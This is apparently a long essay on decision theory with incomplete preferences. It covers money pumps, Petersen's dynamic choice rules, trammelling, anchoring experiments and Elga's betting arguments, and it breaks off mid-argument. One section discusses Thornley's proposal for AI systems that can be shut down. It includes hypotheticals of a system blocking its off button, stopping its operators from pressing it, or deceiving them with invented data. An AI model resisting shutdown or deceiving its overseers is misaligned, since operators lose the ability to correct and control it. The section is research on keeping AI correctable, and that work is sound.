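Sophisticated agents use backward induction, which needs a prediction for each later choice, but no prediction is available when the agent faces a tie or a gap. Petersen handles this with a procedure from Rabinowicz called splitting. For each acceptable later choice, the agent works out what it should do if it were going to make that choice, and then it compares the answers.

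Proposition 4 shows that splitting combined with ordinary Strong Maximality can still miss gains, because backward induction compares only a few options at a time. For example, suppose the teacher can pick Carol now or go on to choose between Ann and Bob. She predicts that she would pick Ann over Bob, so she compares Carol with Ann, finds them unranked and may pick Carol. If she had compared all three students together, she would have ruled out Bob because she ranks Ann above him, and Carol because she ranks Bob above her, leaving Ann. A fully transitive ranking would avoid this problem by putting Ann above Carol.

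By Proposition 5, a sophisticated agent that uses Dynamic Strong Maximality and knows what follows each choice always reaches a result that is not ruled out when all results are compared. Proposition 6 covers chance events and drops the restriction on probabilities, so the guarantee holds even when someone is predicting the agent's later choices.

When chance is involved, the theorems compare lotteries, which are sets of possible results with their probabilities, so they don't protect the agent from bad luck. An agent can rationally accept a gamble and still end up with less than it started with, as an expected-utility maximizer can. A later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, returns to transitive preferences and, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, identifies the most permissive rule of this kind for an agent with gaps.

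### Offers the agent did not expect

Like the whole-plan rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality secures the gain in the SWEETENING CASE only for an agent that knows the offers. If the agent believes that the album is the last offer, it may keep the egg and later discover that it missed the gain. Petersen attributes this to the agent's ignorance, not to the gaps in its preferences. A full ranking would not prevent the mistake, since an agent that was exactly indifferent between the egg and the album could also make it, and an agent that strictly preferred the egg would make it every time.

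The same excuse applies to losses, but Thornley has become less confident that advance knowledge is a fair assumption when predicting how advanced AI systems will behave. For transitive preferences, the argument that doesn't assume foresight removes much of this worry, because an agent that can always refuse a trade is safe from strict losses whether or not it knows the offers in advance, though it still has no protection against missed gains.

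In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell focus on missed gains. Their agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Suppose it holds mushroom and follows the keep-unless-better rule, trading only for something it prefers. It then refuses anchovy and misses the pepperoni, just as the agent in the SWEETENING CASE misses the better egg. Thornley replied that this rule is at fault. Under the whole-plan rule, the agent would accept the anchovy.

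Wentworth answered that such an agent has to know which trades it will get, not just that future trades are possible, and it may have no idea whether anyone will offer pepperoni. He also distrusted arguments based on small decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and their consequences. He suspected that such trees implicitly give many trades no chance of happening, so the examples might fail in a larger world. A reader asked about this suspicion in response to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

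Thornley's response was to treat an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Take the agent that scores the egg at 100 on both utility functions and the album at 110 and 90. Suppose that if it accepts the album, it has a 10% chance of ending with the egg plus a dollar and will otherwise keep the album. This lottery is worth

0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 110 = 109.1

on one function and

0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 90 = 91.1

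on the other. The agent therefore has a gap between the lottery and the egg, and it may keep the egg.

Another participant in the discussion objected that accepting the album is better if we consider each case separately. If the better egg turns up, the agent gets something it prefers to the egg. If not, it has the album, which it does not rank below the egg. On this view, an agent should prefer one lottery to another if it is sometimes better and never worse.

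Thornley replied that if "never worse" includes gaps, this principle leads in a circle. Let a fair coin decide between two prizes, and suppose the gaps between the egg (A) and the album (B) survive a dollar's difference on either side. The principle then requires the agent to prefer:

- B to a lottery that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails, because B is better on heads and there is a gap on tails;
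- that lottery to A, because there is a gap on heads and A+ is better on tails;
- A to a lottery that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails, because A is better on heads and there is a gap on tails;
- that lottery to B, because there is a gap on heads and B+ is better on tails.

The agent would have gone from B back to B through four strict preferences. A principle meant to keep it from missing a gain would give it circular preferences, which can force a loss. A weaker principle is safe. Under it, the agent prefers one lottery to another if the first lottery's result is at least as preferred in every case and strictly preferred in some. This does not require the agent to accept the album, because the album is not at least as preferred as the egg.

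Petersen answers the worry about small trees by pointing out that his theorems hold for trees of any size or complexity. They apply whenever some tree correctly represents the agent's situation and the agent applies the rule to it. If the agent has the wrong tree, its mistakes come from its beliefs, and an agent with complete preferences would go wrong in the same class of situations. He also extends the rule to agents that discover new options along the way, although this can close some of the gaps in their preferences.

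This meets the objection in principle, but it doesn't make planning easy. If an agent can accept or refuse each of twenty offers, there are more than a million sequences of answers, even without counting chance events. An agent that can't search them all can still use the no-worse-than-rejected rule, which requires only the record and the current offer. The agent will avoid strict losses if it can always keep what it has, but it may miss some gains.

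### Lotteries between the album and the soured egg

A trader could also sell the agent a lottery. This objection grew out of a question about what it means to prefer something. In the SOURING CASE, an agent that has given up the egg will always choose the album over the soured egg. A commenter asked how this differs from preferring the album. Thornley answered that it depends on the definition of preference. If preferring the album just means reliably choosing it, there is no difference. But the definition could also require the agent to take opportunities to make the album more likely and the soured egg less likely, and the rule does not make the agent do that.

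The reply to Thornley was that this leaves an opening. Instead of choosing between the album and the soured egg, the agent could face two lotteries that mix them in different proportions. With the same scores as before, they might be:

| Option | Score on one function | Score on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 100 | 100 |
| Lottery X: 90% album, 10% soured egg | 108.9 | 90.9 |
| Lottery Y: 10% album, 90% soured egg | 100.1 | 98.1 |

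The agent has a preference gap between X and Y, and another between Y and the egg it gave up, so the no-worse-than-rejected rule permits Y. An agent that takes Y has a 90% chance of ending up with the egg minus a dollar.

That is not yet a money pump, since the agent does not rank Y below the egg. On one of its utility functions, a 10% chance of the album is worth slightly more than the dollar it will probably lose. But if the agent can randomize its own choices, it can do better by keeping the egg with probability 8/9, and otherwise making the swap and choosing X. Its chance of getting the album is then 1/9 × 9/10, or 10%, the same as under Y. Its chance of ending with the soured egg falls from 90% to about 1%, and the rest of the time it keeps the original egg. This plan scores about 0.89 points higher than Y on both functions.

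So the objection succeeds against the no-worse-than-rejected rule if the agent could have randomized, because nobody offered the agent the better plan and the plan therefore never appeared on the record. An agent that used the whole-plan rule would avoid Y if its list of plans included randomized ones.

Including coin tosses among the options can also rule out choices that seem reasonable. For example, a compromise might score 4 on each of two functions, while one alternative scores 10 and 0 and the other scores 0 and 10. The whole-plan rule permits the compromise if these are the only options. But a coin toss between the two alternatives has an expected score of 5 on each function, so the agent must prefer the toss to the compromise, even though it prefers neither alternative to it.

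*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) argues that preferences like this are implausible. Under its principle of Negative Dominance, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that this principle conflicts with Independence when an agent has gaps across a rich enough range of options. Independence requires a preference between two options to survive mixing each with the same third option in the same proportion. The paper recommends giving up Independence. An agent that did so could keep the compromise and still reject Y, because the randomized plan can be matched with Y case by case so that it gives either the same result or the egg in place of the soured egg.

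## How the order of offers decides the outcome

Ines and Omar have the same preferences, and both follow the no-worse-than-rejected rule. They prefer the egg (A) to the egg less a dollar (A−), and the album (B) to the album less a dollar (B−), but neither ranks any version of the egg against any version of the album. Ines began with the egg and swapped it for the album, so the egg is on her record. Omar did the reverse, so the album is on his. Each must then pay a one-dollar tax, and then a dealer lets them each choose again between the two items.

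Both now face a choice between A− and B−. Ines prefers the egg she gave up to A−, so the rule bars A− and she takes B−. Omar prefers the album he gave up to B−, so the rule bars B− and he takes A−. Someone with the same preferences and an empty record could take either. Decision theorists call this path dependence, meaning that the same preferences and options lead to different choices after different histories.

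The record matters here because the agent's ranking has gaps. Suppose instead that an agent has a full, transitive ranking and can always keep what it holds. It never trades for anything worse, so nothing on its record ranks above its current holding. Any offer at least as good as that holding is therefore at least as good as everything on the record, so the rule never bars a trade the agent would otherwise have made. The agent may still break ties differently on different days, but not because of its record.

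The order of offers also determines whether a set of choices harms the agent. Suppose an agent takes A− over the album, the egg over A−, and the album over the egg. These choices form a cycle. If the agent starts with the album, it can make all three swaps in that order without breaking the rule, and it ends with the album at no cost. If it starts with the egg, swapping it for the album and then the album for A− would leave it a dollar worse off. The rule blocks that last swap, although it allowed the same swap when the agent had never given up the egg. Mandler (2025) makes the general point in *The Rationality of Choice* that if we define preferences by choices, a sequence of choices can be intransitive without leaving the agent worse off.

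### Steering an agent across a gap

A trader who controls the offers can use this freedom. Suppose an agent holds the egg and tosses a coin whenever its preferences don't settle a choice. The trader wants it to end up with the album, so he offers the album, offers it again if the agent refuses, and stops as soon as it accepts. The no-worse-than-rejected rule permits a late acceptance, because the album is not worse than itself. The chance that the agent still has the egg after *n* offers is

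(1/2)ⁿ,

which is less than one in a thousand after ten offers. A trader who wanted an agent to give up the album for the egg could use the same method. The no-return rule would stop this, since an agent that had once refused the album could never accept it, but only if the agent recognised each new offer as the same album.

The agent has not lost by its own preferences, because it does not rank the album below the egg. But a series of such swaps can leave it with an option very different from the one it started with. Suppose it has two utility functions and starts with an option that scores 100 on each. A trader offers it an option that scores 101 and 50, and then one that scores 102 and 0. Neither is strictly worse than any option the agent has given up, so it may accept both. A different trader could lead an identical agent to an option that scores 0 and 102.

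The rule can then keep the agent where the trader left it. If the agent holds an option that scores 102 and 0, the rule bars it from accepting a compromise that scores 99 and 99, because it once gave up an option that scored 100 on both functions. It may still return to that original option. So "never strictly worse than what it gave up" is a weak guarantee when the gaps are wide, because a gain of two points on one function satisfies it, whatever happens on the other.

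A trader has less power over an agent that knows all the offers in advance. If the agent uses Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule for excluding plans with inferior results, it can reach exactly the results that remain after it compares them all together. The order of the offers therefore doesn't change which of the same results it may choose. The trader can still influence the agent by deciding which results to include.

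### Whether the record fills the gaps

Charlie Steiner, commenting on EJT's defence of gaps, argued that an agent with gaps in its ranking and a memory of its past choices will come to look like an agent without gaps. To an observer, it seems to give equal value to whichever options it happened to choose between first. If it runs for long enough, it may already have faced every option people could offer it, and its behaviour will then fit a full ranking even though its own ranking is still incomplete.

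Another participant replied that the choices reveal less than this. If an agent regularly swaps the egg for the album and then keeps the album when offered A−, we learn only that it doesn't strictly prefer the egg or A− to the album. We don't learn what it would choose between the album and A− with no history. Thornley called Steiner's point a good one and said he was still working out his view. He thought it mattered a great deal whether the threat of exploitation makes an agent fill all its gaps at the start, or only fill particular gaps when a series of offers requires it.

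We can test Steiner's description on an agent that has swapped the egg for the album and back, so both are on its record. The table compares this agent with one that is exactly indifferent between the egg and the album.

| Options | Agent with a gap and a record | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Either | Either |
| A or B− | A | A |
| A− or B | B | B |
| A or B+ | Either | B+ |
| A+ or B | Either | A+ |

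When one item is slightly worse, the indifferent agent and the agent with a gap behave alike, because the record of options turned down rules out the worse version. When one item is slightly better, the indifferent agent always takes it, while the agent with a gap may refuse it. If agents keep such a record, a tester can therefore detect a gap by making an item slightly better, but not by making one slightly worse.

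Steiner's description does fit if no new options can turn up. Once A+ and B+ are also on the record, the rule bars the plain egg and the plain album, and the agent moves freely between A+ and B+. It then behaves like an agent that is indifferent between the best options and prefers them to all the others. Thornley accepted that we can always describe an agent this way if it avoids inferior results. The remaining dispute is about how the agent behaves when it meets options it hadn't considered, and whether its earlier choices should count as filling the gaps in its preferences.

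### What Petersen's results guarantee

Thornley cares about this because he hopes to use gaps to build AI systems that people can switch off. He proposes training a system to have a gap between any two courses of events in which it shuts down at different times. The system would then have no reason to give anything up for an earlier or later shutdown, though it would still prefer to do good work until it was shut down. If its past choices turned those gaps into preferences, it could gain a reason to stop people from pressing its off button, or to press the button itself.

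*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this "trammelling", meaning that repeated choice shrinks the set of options an agent may choose. Petersen and his co-author on this part, Eric Chen, argue that trammelling does not occur for an agent that knows which offers might come. They distinguish between what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it does choose. Their example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to the water, and its walk doesn't show that it prefers hay. Similarly, an agent that picks one acceptable plan and follows it loses no options beyond those it gave up by choosing the plan. The plan also covers any offer that later comes up by chance, provided the agent had thought that offer possible.

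This argument doesn't work for an agent that discovers new options, because no plan could have covered them. Suppose the agent swaps the egg for the album, believing the offers have ended, and a trader then offers A−. As in the SOURING CASE, the agent must refuse, so it will reliably choose the album over A− despite the gap between them. Petersen accepts that this kind of trammelling happens, and he proves limits on it for series without chance events.

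Proposition 7 covers an agent that learns of new choices but no new results. For instance, it may find that it can still go back to the egg after taking the album. No trammelling occurs in that case, and the agent stays as free to choose between the acceptable results as it was at the start.

For new results, Petersen extends his rule so that the agent never picks an option if it knew earlier that it could have had a better one. Under this extended rule, an agent with transitive preferences can still choose freely among options if it can't rank any of them against each other and none of them is strictly worse than any other option it has known (Proposition 8).

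Proposition 9 groups all options into comparability classes, so that the agent can compare two options if and only if they are in the same class. It shows that the agent's choice stays free among at least as many options as there are classes, no matter how its knowledge grows. Corollary 2 gives a further bound under the same assumptions, and Petersen concludes that the number of classes permanently limits how far his rule can fill the gaps.

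He illustrates this with options written as pairs (*s*, *c*). The agent can compare two options only if they have the same *s*, and it then prefers the one with the higher *c*. We could read *s* as the day on which a system shuts down and *c* as the number of coins it collects before then. Suppose there are five options:

| Shutdown | Options | Best in class |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | (1, 5), (1, 3) | (1, 5) |
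| Day 2 | (2, 4), (2, 2) | (2, 4) |
| Day 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The best option in each of the three classes stays open to free choice, so the agent has at least three such options. It may pick (3, 1) over (1, 5) or the reverse, whatever it has done before. If it discovers (2, 7), that option replaces (2, 4), and there are still three.

Petersen's theorem protects the choice between (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 1), but it doesn't ensure that the agent will ever see those options again. Suppose the agent has passed up (1, 5), has never had the chance to take (2, 4), and now has to choose between (1, 3) and (2, 2). It can't compare them, but (1, 3) is worse than the option it passed up, so it must take (2, 2). As long as nobody offers it five coins or more with a shutdown on day 1, it will reliably choose a later shutdown over an earlier one.

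Many ordinary gaps also don't meet the conditions of Proposition 9. An agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. It can then compare the egg plus the money with both the album and the plain egg, but it can't compare the album with the plain egg, so its options don't divide into separate classes. Thornley's design fits the proposition better, because he wants a gap between every pair of outcomes with different shutdown times, however good one of them is.

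### The objection that the gaps close at once

Wentworth objected to Petersen's treatment of offers the agent knows about. As Wentworth understood the rule, the agent picks one of several acceptable plans at the start and from then on acts as though it had a full ranking that fits that plan. Petersen did not count this as trammelling because all of those plans were acceptable at the start, and picking one did not change that. Wentworth thought this only moved all the trammelling to the first step. Someone worried about an off button cares what the system does, and a system could settle on a plan in which the button stays unpressed and then stop its operators from pressing it.

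Petersen replied that a single choice, whether of an item or of a plan, doesn't reveal a full ranking. If an agent is offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar, or the album, and takes the album, that doesn't show that it prefers the album to the egg plus a dollar, because it might take the egg plus a dollar if offered the same options again. He cares about what an agent may choose as well as what it does choose, because an agent that finds several outcomes acceptable has no reason to spend anything on making one of them more likely than another. He agreed that this was not enough to make a system safe to switch off, and that Thornley's proposal needed its other requirements too.

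Wentworth has a point about any single run. Once an agent has committed to a plan, knowing that it might have chosen differently does little to help an operator who wants it to do something else. Petersen's reply concerns how the agent would act if it faced the choice afresh, and whether it would have paid to influence the outcome before it chose.

Thornley's answer relies on the fact that trammelling can only turn gaps into preferences. It can't reverse a preference that the agent already has. So he wants the system to have a strict preference against resisting shutdown from the beginning. His principle, Timestep Dominance, compares two actions separately for each time at which shutdown might occur. If one action is at least as good for every shutdown time and better for some, the agent must prefer it. He gives an example in which a system can leave its button alone or block it:

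| Action | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 point (90% chance) | 3 points (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 0 points (10% chance) | 2 points (90% chance) | 1.8 |

Blocking the button loses the system a point but makes a late shutdown much more likely. A system that maximized its average score would block the button. A system that follows Timestep Dominance leaves it alone, because doing so scores one point more for any given shutdown time.

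Past choices could undermine this only through an odd sequence of events. The system would first have to choose between one guaranteed point with an early shutdown and two guaranteed points with a late one, and come to favour the second option. It would then have to start treating outcomes as possible after giving them zero probability. Thornley expects that competent agents won't revise their beliefs like this, though he said he was not yet confident in the argument.

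A critic in the same discussion pointed to the assumption that resistance always uses up resources. A system with idle computing time might take control of its button without giving anything up. It might also save resources by deceiving its operators with invented data instead of collecting real data. Leaving the button alone is then no longer better for every shutdown time, so the principle doesn't require the system to leave it alone.

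### Predicting what an agent will do

Bales treats an agent's preferences as its dispositions to choose, because he wants to predict how AI systems will behave and takes no position on how they work inside. He understands Thornley as asking a different question, whether advanced AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. If we only want to predict behaviour, it matters less whether the agent's inner ranking has gaps than whether we can predict its choices correctly by assuming a full ranking.

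But Bales also shows that it is too easy to fit a full ranking to an agent's choices. He imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We could say that it prefers a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third. Its preferences are then not circular. We can similarly include the history in each of Ines's options and say that she ranks "A− after giving up the egg" below "B− after giving up the egg". Her choices then fit a full ranking from the start.

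Any behaviour can fit some utility function, so Bales concludes that the model is informative only if we can also say what sort of utility function the agent is likely to have. He suggests that understanding an AI system's goals may tell us more than knowing the mathematical form of its preferences, and he recommends using several models together. To predict which of Ines and Omar will take A−, an observer needs to know their records as well as their preferences.

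Even if a record of past choices filled every gap in an agent's ranking, how dangerous the agent was would still depend on what the ranking covered and which actions the agent considered. Existing chess programs play far better than any person, but they choose only among legal moves and don't try to influence anything outside the game. Omohundro had expected a chess-playing machine to resist shutdown and seize resources.

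### First choices and later prices in people

People also seem to let early, arbitrary choices shape later ones. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, depending on a random draw, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

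Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered an average of $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. They seemed to know how the products compared, but not how much money either was worth.

The researchers call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They suggest that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices for a product instead of a single value. Suppose someone would certainly buy an average wine for less than $5 and certainly refuse it for more than $30. Her preferences don't determine whether she buys it at $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes. If a seller then offers her a better wine for $25, she will say yes again, because she has already accepted a worse one at that price. The researchers observe that someone who remembered every past choice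 and accepted transitivity would never violate it. Her consistency would come from her memory, so it wouldn't show that she had a settled value for wine beforehand.

Products have market prices that students might try to guess, so the other experiments used an unpleasant noise. In one, 132 participants heard a 30-second sample and were asked whether they would hear it again for either 10 cents or 50 cents, depending on their group, while a comparison group was not asked. All the participants then stated the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. The average was about 40 cents after the low figure, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents in the comparison group. All three groups asked more for longer sounds, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds.

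The next experiment tested order directly. Ninety students priced sounds lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some began with the shortest and others with the longest. Their average prices were:

| Length of sound | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The students' first prices were fairly close, although one sound was six times as long as the other. Those who started with the short sound then raised their price as the sounds got longer, and those who started with the long sound lowered their price as the sounds got shorter. As a result, students who heard the sounds in different orders asked for quite different amounts for the same 300 seconds of noise.

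The first suggested payment also kept influencing people after they had seen later ones. In another experiment, 44 students considered suggested payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different sounds, either in that order or in reverse. By the third sound, both groups had seen all three figures, but those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents.

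The effect persisted when groups of six to eight students bid against each other to be paid for hearing the noise. Bids within each group moved closer together, but they still differed between groups with different starting figures. The average payment per sound was 59 cents in the groups that started from a dollar and 8 cents in those that started from 10 cents.

Later studies suggest that the original effects were unusually large. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that repeated the manipulation with ordinary goods and found very weak effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a failed replication, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that its results were entirely consistent with the original. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies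 and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early studies reported. The effect was weaker for selling prices than for buying prices, and financial incentives made no clear difference. The analysis measured how far an arbitrary number moves a person's stated price, but not whether the person's later prices follow from the first, which is the part that most resembles a record of past choices.

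### Arbitrary choices as precedents

*Choices without preferences* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*, argues that this behaviour can be rational for someone with incomplete preferences. It divides the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which concerns how a person evaluates options, and what it calls implementation theory, which concerns how the person should act when those evaluations leave a choice open. One good way of acting is coherent arbitrariness, which means choosing arbitrarily the first time and then treating that choice as a precedent. Another is to stay with what one has.

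Following precedents restricts an agent more than the no-worse-than-rejected rule does. Suppose an agent swaps the egg for the album, later returns to the egg, and is then offered the album plus a dollar. Under the rule it may refuse, because the egg isn't worse than anything on its record. An agent that follows precedents has to accept, because it once treated the album as at least as good as the egg, and the album plus a dollar is better than the album. Its past choice settles a comparison that the rule leaves open. Each arbitrary choice moves such an agent towards a full ranking, and a trader who makes the early offers can influence which ranking it reaches.

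The supplement to *Choices without preferences* tests the policy in a computer simulation. Each simulated agent holds two goods, and each good has two scores between 0 and 1. The agent prefers one good to another only if the first scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one. In each of 50 rounds, the agent can exchange one of its goods for a randomly drawn alternative. The simulation gives two agents with different policies the same offers, then checks whether either agent's goods are definitely better by their shared preferences. It repeats this a million times for each pair of policies.

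With perfect memory, agents that followed precedents often did better than agents that chose at random whenever their preferences left a choice open, and they never did worse. They also never did worse than agents that refused every trade their preferences didn't require, but they did better in only 0.34% of cases.

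## Whether past choices should count at all

An agent that follows precedents, or consults a record of what it turned down, lets options it no longer has affect its choice. Many philosophers think this is a mistake. They argue that having once owned the egg gives the agent no reason to choose the album over the egg less a dollar. Much of the argument comes from the debate about imprecise probabilities that produced Weatherson's Caprice rule.

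### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks whether a perfectly rational agent could have a range of probabilities for a claim instead of a single number. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence seems too thin to support an exact probability, such as 54%, that the next object will be toothpaste, so many philosophers would accept a range, perhaps from 10% to 80%.

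Elga argues against this with two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 only | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet 2 only | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

The agent decides whether to take Bet 1, then immediately decides whether to take Bet 2. It knows the whole arrangement in advance, and its opinion of H doesn't change. It cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

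If *p* is the probability of H, Bet 1 is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars and Bet 2 is worth 25*p* − 10. An agent with a single value for *p* takes Bet 1 if *p* is below 60% and Bet 2 if *p* is above 40%, so it always takes at least one. For an agent whose values for *p* range from 10% to 80%, Bet 1 is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet 2 between −$7.50 and $10. Each bet therefore seems optional. But an agent that refuses both gets nothing, when it could have had a certain $5 by taking both.

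This is a missed gain, like the one in the SWEETENING CASE, and the no-worse-than-rejected rule does not prevent it. After the agent refuses Bet 1, its record contains only Bet 1, and the agent has a gap between Bet 1 and nothing. No single offer contained the sure $5, so the agent never turned it down. The whole-plan rule prevents the mistake because it compares final results.

### Three repairs that use the past

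Elga considers three ways to connect the two choices. Each rules out refusing both bets but lets an agent refuse Bet 2 if it was never offered Bet 1.

The first, Narrow, changes the agent's beliefs. When it refuses Bet 1, its range for H shrinks to between 60% and 80%. Bet 2 is then worth at least $5, so the agent takes it. Elga objects that the agent has learned nothing about H. Suppose someone is unsure whether it will rain and could reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket. Narrow would make them confident of rain if they chose the poncho and confident of dry weather if they chose the jacket, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

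Under Plan, an agent that refuses Bet 1 also forms a plan to take Bet 2, without changing its beliefs. It carries out the plan unless something unforeseen happens.

Sequence, which Elga adapts partly from Caprice, applies standards of rationality to series of choices as well as to single ones. Refusing Bet 1 is rational, and so is refusing Bet 2, but refusing both in sequence is not. Sequence is close to the whole-plan rule.

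### The case of Sally

Elga's argument against Plan and Sequence uses a woman called Sally, who cares only about money and has a very wide range of probabilities for rain. In one situation, she refuses Bet 1 and then gets the offer of Bet 2. In the other, Bet 2 is the only offer she ever gets. The argument runs as follows:

1. Taking Bet 2 has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it.
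2. Sally knows this, has the same beliefs about rain in both situations, and cares only about money.
3. If two choices are alike in every respect that an agent cares about, rationality makes the same demands on the agent in both.
4. Rationality therefore makes the same demands on Sally in both situations.

Plan conflicts with this conclusion because it requires Sally to take Bet 2 if she has refused Bet 1, but lets her refuse Bet 2 if it is the only offer. Sequence conflicts with it too, because refusing Bet 2 completes an irrational series only if she has already refused Bet 1. (The published paper transposes the two situations when it states these results.)

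A defender of Plan could say that the situations differ because Sally would be breaking a plan in only one. Elga asks whether she minds breaking plans. If she does, she cares about something besides money, and the example has changed. If she doesn't, it is hard to see why breaking one should count against her choice, and Elga compares a bare rule against breaking plans to one against breaking mirrors.

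The same reasoning applies to the no-worse-than-rejected rule, which lets an agent swap the album for the egg minus a dollar only if it never gave up the egg. If the agent cares only about what it ends up with, Elga's third premise implies that the rule can't be a requirement of rationality.

### Replies from defenders of imprecise probabilities

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, restates Elga's argument as three conditions on any rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities:

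- Imprecision: the rule must not make the agent act exactly like one with precise probabilities.
- Acceptance: the rule must not let the agent refuse both bets.
- Separability: the rule must treat Bet 2 the same way whether the agent refused Bet 1 or never had the offer.

Elga holds that no acceptable rule meets all three, and concludes that a perfectly rational agent has precise probabilities.

One could give up Imprecision by having the agent use the midpoint of its range, which is 45% for a range from 10% to 80%. It would then pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Elga replies that evidence too thin to fix an exact probability is also too thin to fix an exact price.

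Acceptance has more critics. Elga reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi knew his theory could permit an agent to refuse both bets, and accepted this. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall called anyone who refused both sides of a bet a coward, and answered that cowards may be rational. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the agent never chooses directly between taking both bets and taking neither, because its decision on Bet 2 is still open when it decides on Bet 1. The usual ban on choosing an option that is worse whatever happens therefore doesn't apply. Elga admits that he has no further argument for Acceptance and asks readers to picture an agent that refuses both bets. Most people would probably agree with him that the agent has done something foolish, since it knew about both offers in advance.

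Other replies accept Acceptance and Separability but hold that some rule can satisfy both. One candidate is maximin, which tells the agent to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value across the agent's range of probabilities. If the agent has taken Bet 1, taking Bet 2 guarantees $5, while refusing it has a minimum expected value of −$5, so the agent takes Bet 2. If the agent has refused Bet 1, taking Bet 2 has a minimum expected value of −$7.50, while refusing it is worth nothing, so the agent refuses. An agent that foresees this is choosing at the start between a sure $5 and nothing, so it takes both bets.

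The agent's decision on Bet 2 depends on whether it has taken Bet 1, but only because holding Bet 1 changes the consequences it faces. Chandler proves that maximin never lets an agent refuse both bets if the agent remembers its first decision, expects to choose rationally later, and meets some other conditions about its knowledge of itself. More permissive rules, including one that allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the range, can let the agent refuse both bets even under these conditions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong.

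In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that maximin escapes his original argument, but noted that it has other odd results, such as sometimes making an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

### How far looking ahead can replace looking back

Sud proposes a rule that leaves the agent more freedom than maximin. The agent considers only the choices still to come. If one option guarantees an acceptable series of choices whatever the agent does later, the agent must not pick an option that could lead to an unacceptable series. Taking Bet 1 is safe, because the agent will then have either Bet 1 or a sure $5. Refusing Bet 1 is risky, because the agent might then refuse Bet 2 too. So the agent takes Bet 1 without needing to consult its past choices.

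Sud proves that this works for any finite series of choices between two bets on the same claim. But it fails in a game show where a contestant picks one of three doors and then one of three more. Whichever door he picks first, he could then pick a second that leaves him with a worse pair than another he could have chosen. For example, Doors 1 and 5 together pay $5 if a certain claim is true and $9 if it is false, while Doors 2 and 6 pay $7 and $12.

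A simpler example, which Sud credits to Seamus Bradley, has the same structure. An agent must first add a dollar to either the egg or the album, and then choose between the two. If it adds the dollar to the egg, it may then choose the plain album, although it could have had the album plus a dollar. If it adds the dollar to the album, it may end up with the plain egg. Both first steps carry the same risk, so looking ahead doesn't help. An agent that remembers where it could have put the dollar can avoid the mistake by choosing whichever item it improved.

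Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, raises a different objection to the maximin defence. The defence works only if the agent can predict what it will do about Bet 2, and Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities usually can't. Suppose you can pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day. Whether you buy it could depend on a passing mood. If a bookmaker lost your betting slip and repeated the offer five minutes later, you might answer differently without making a mistake.

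Yet the same people would not refuse both of Elga's bets. Mahtani thinks the real puzzle is why their choices vary so much in general but agree in this case. Plan and Sequence could explain this if they apply only when an agent treats several choices as parts of one larger action. She still considers them serious contenders, though their defenders must answer the argument about Sally. Elga's own view also has a problem. If rational people always had precise probabilities and bet accordingly, nearly everyone would be irrational in many ordinary decisions.

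### How Gustafsson turns the SOURING CASE into a forced loss

Gustafsson uses a general version of Separability, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability. It holds that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. He combines it with the Principle of Rational Decomposition, which holds that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational but its series of choices is not, at least one of those choices is irrational. He argues that people act at particular moments, so a ban on a series of choices can guide them only if it rules out some choice in the series.

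Suppose, then, that a gap between the egg and the album is rational. Gustafsson reasons about the SOURING CASE as follows:

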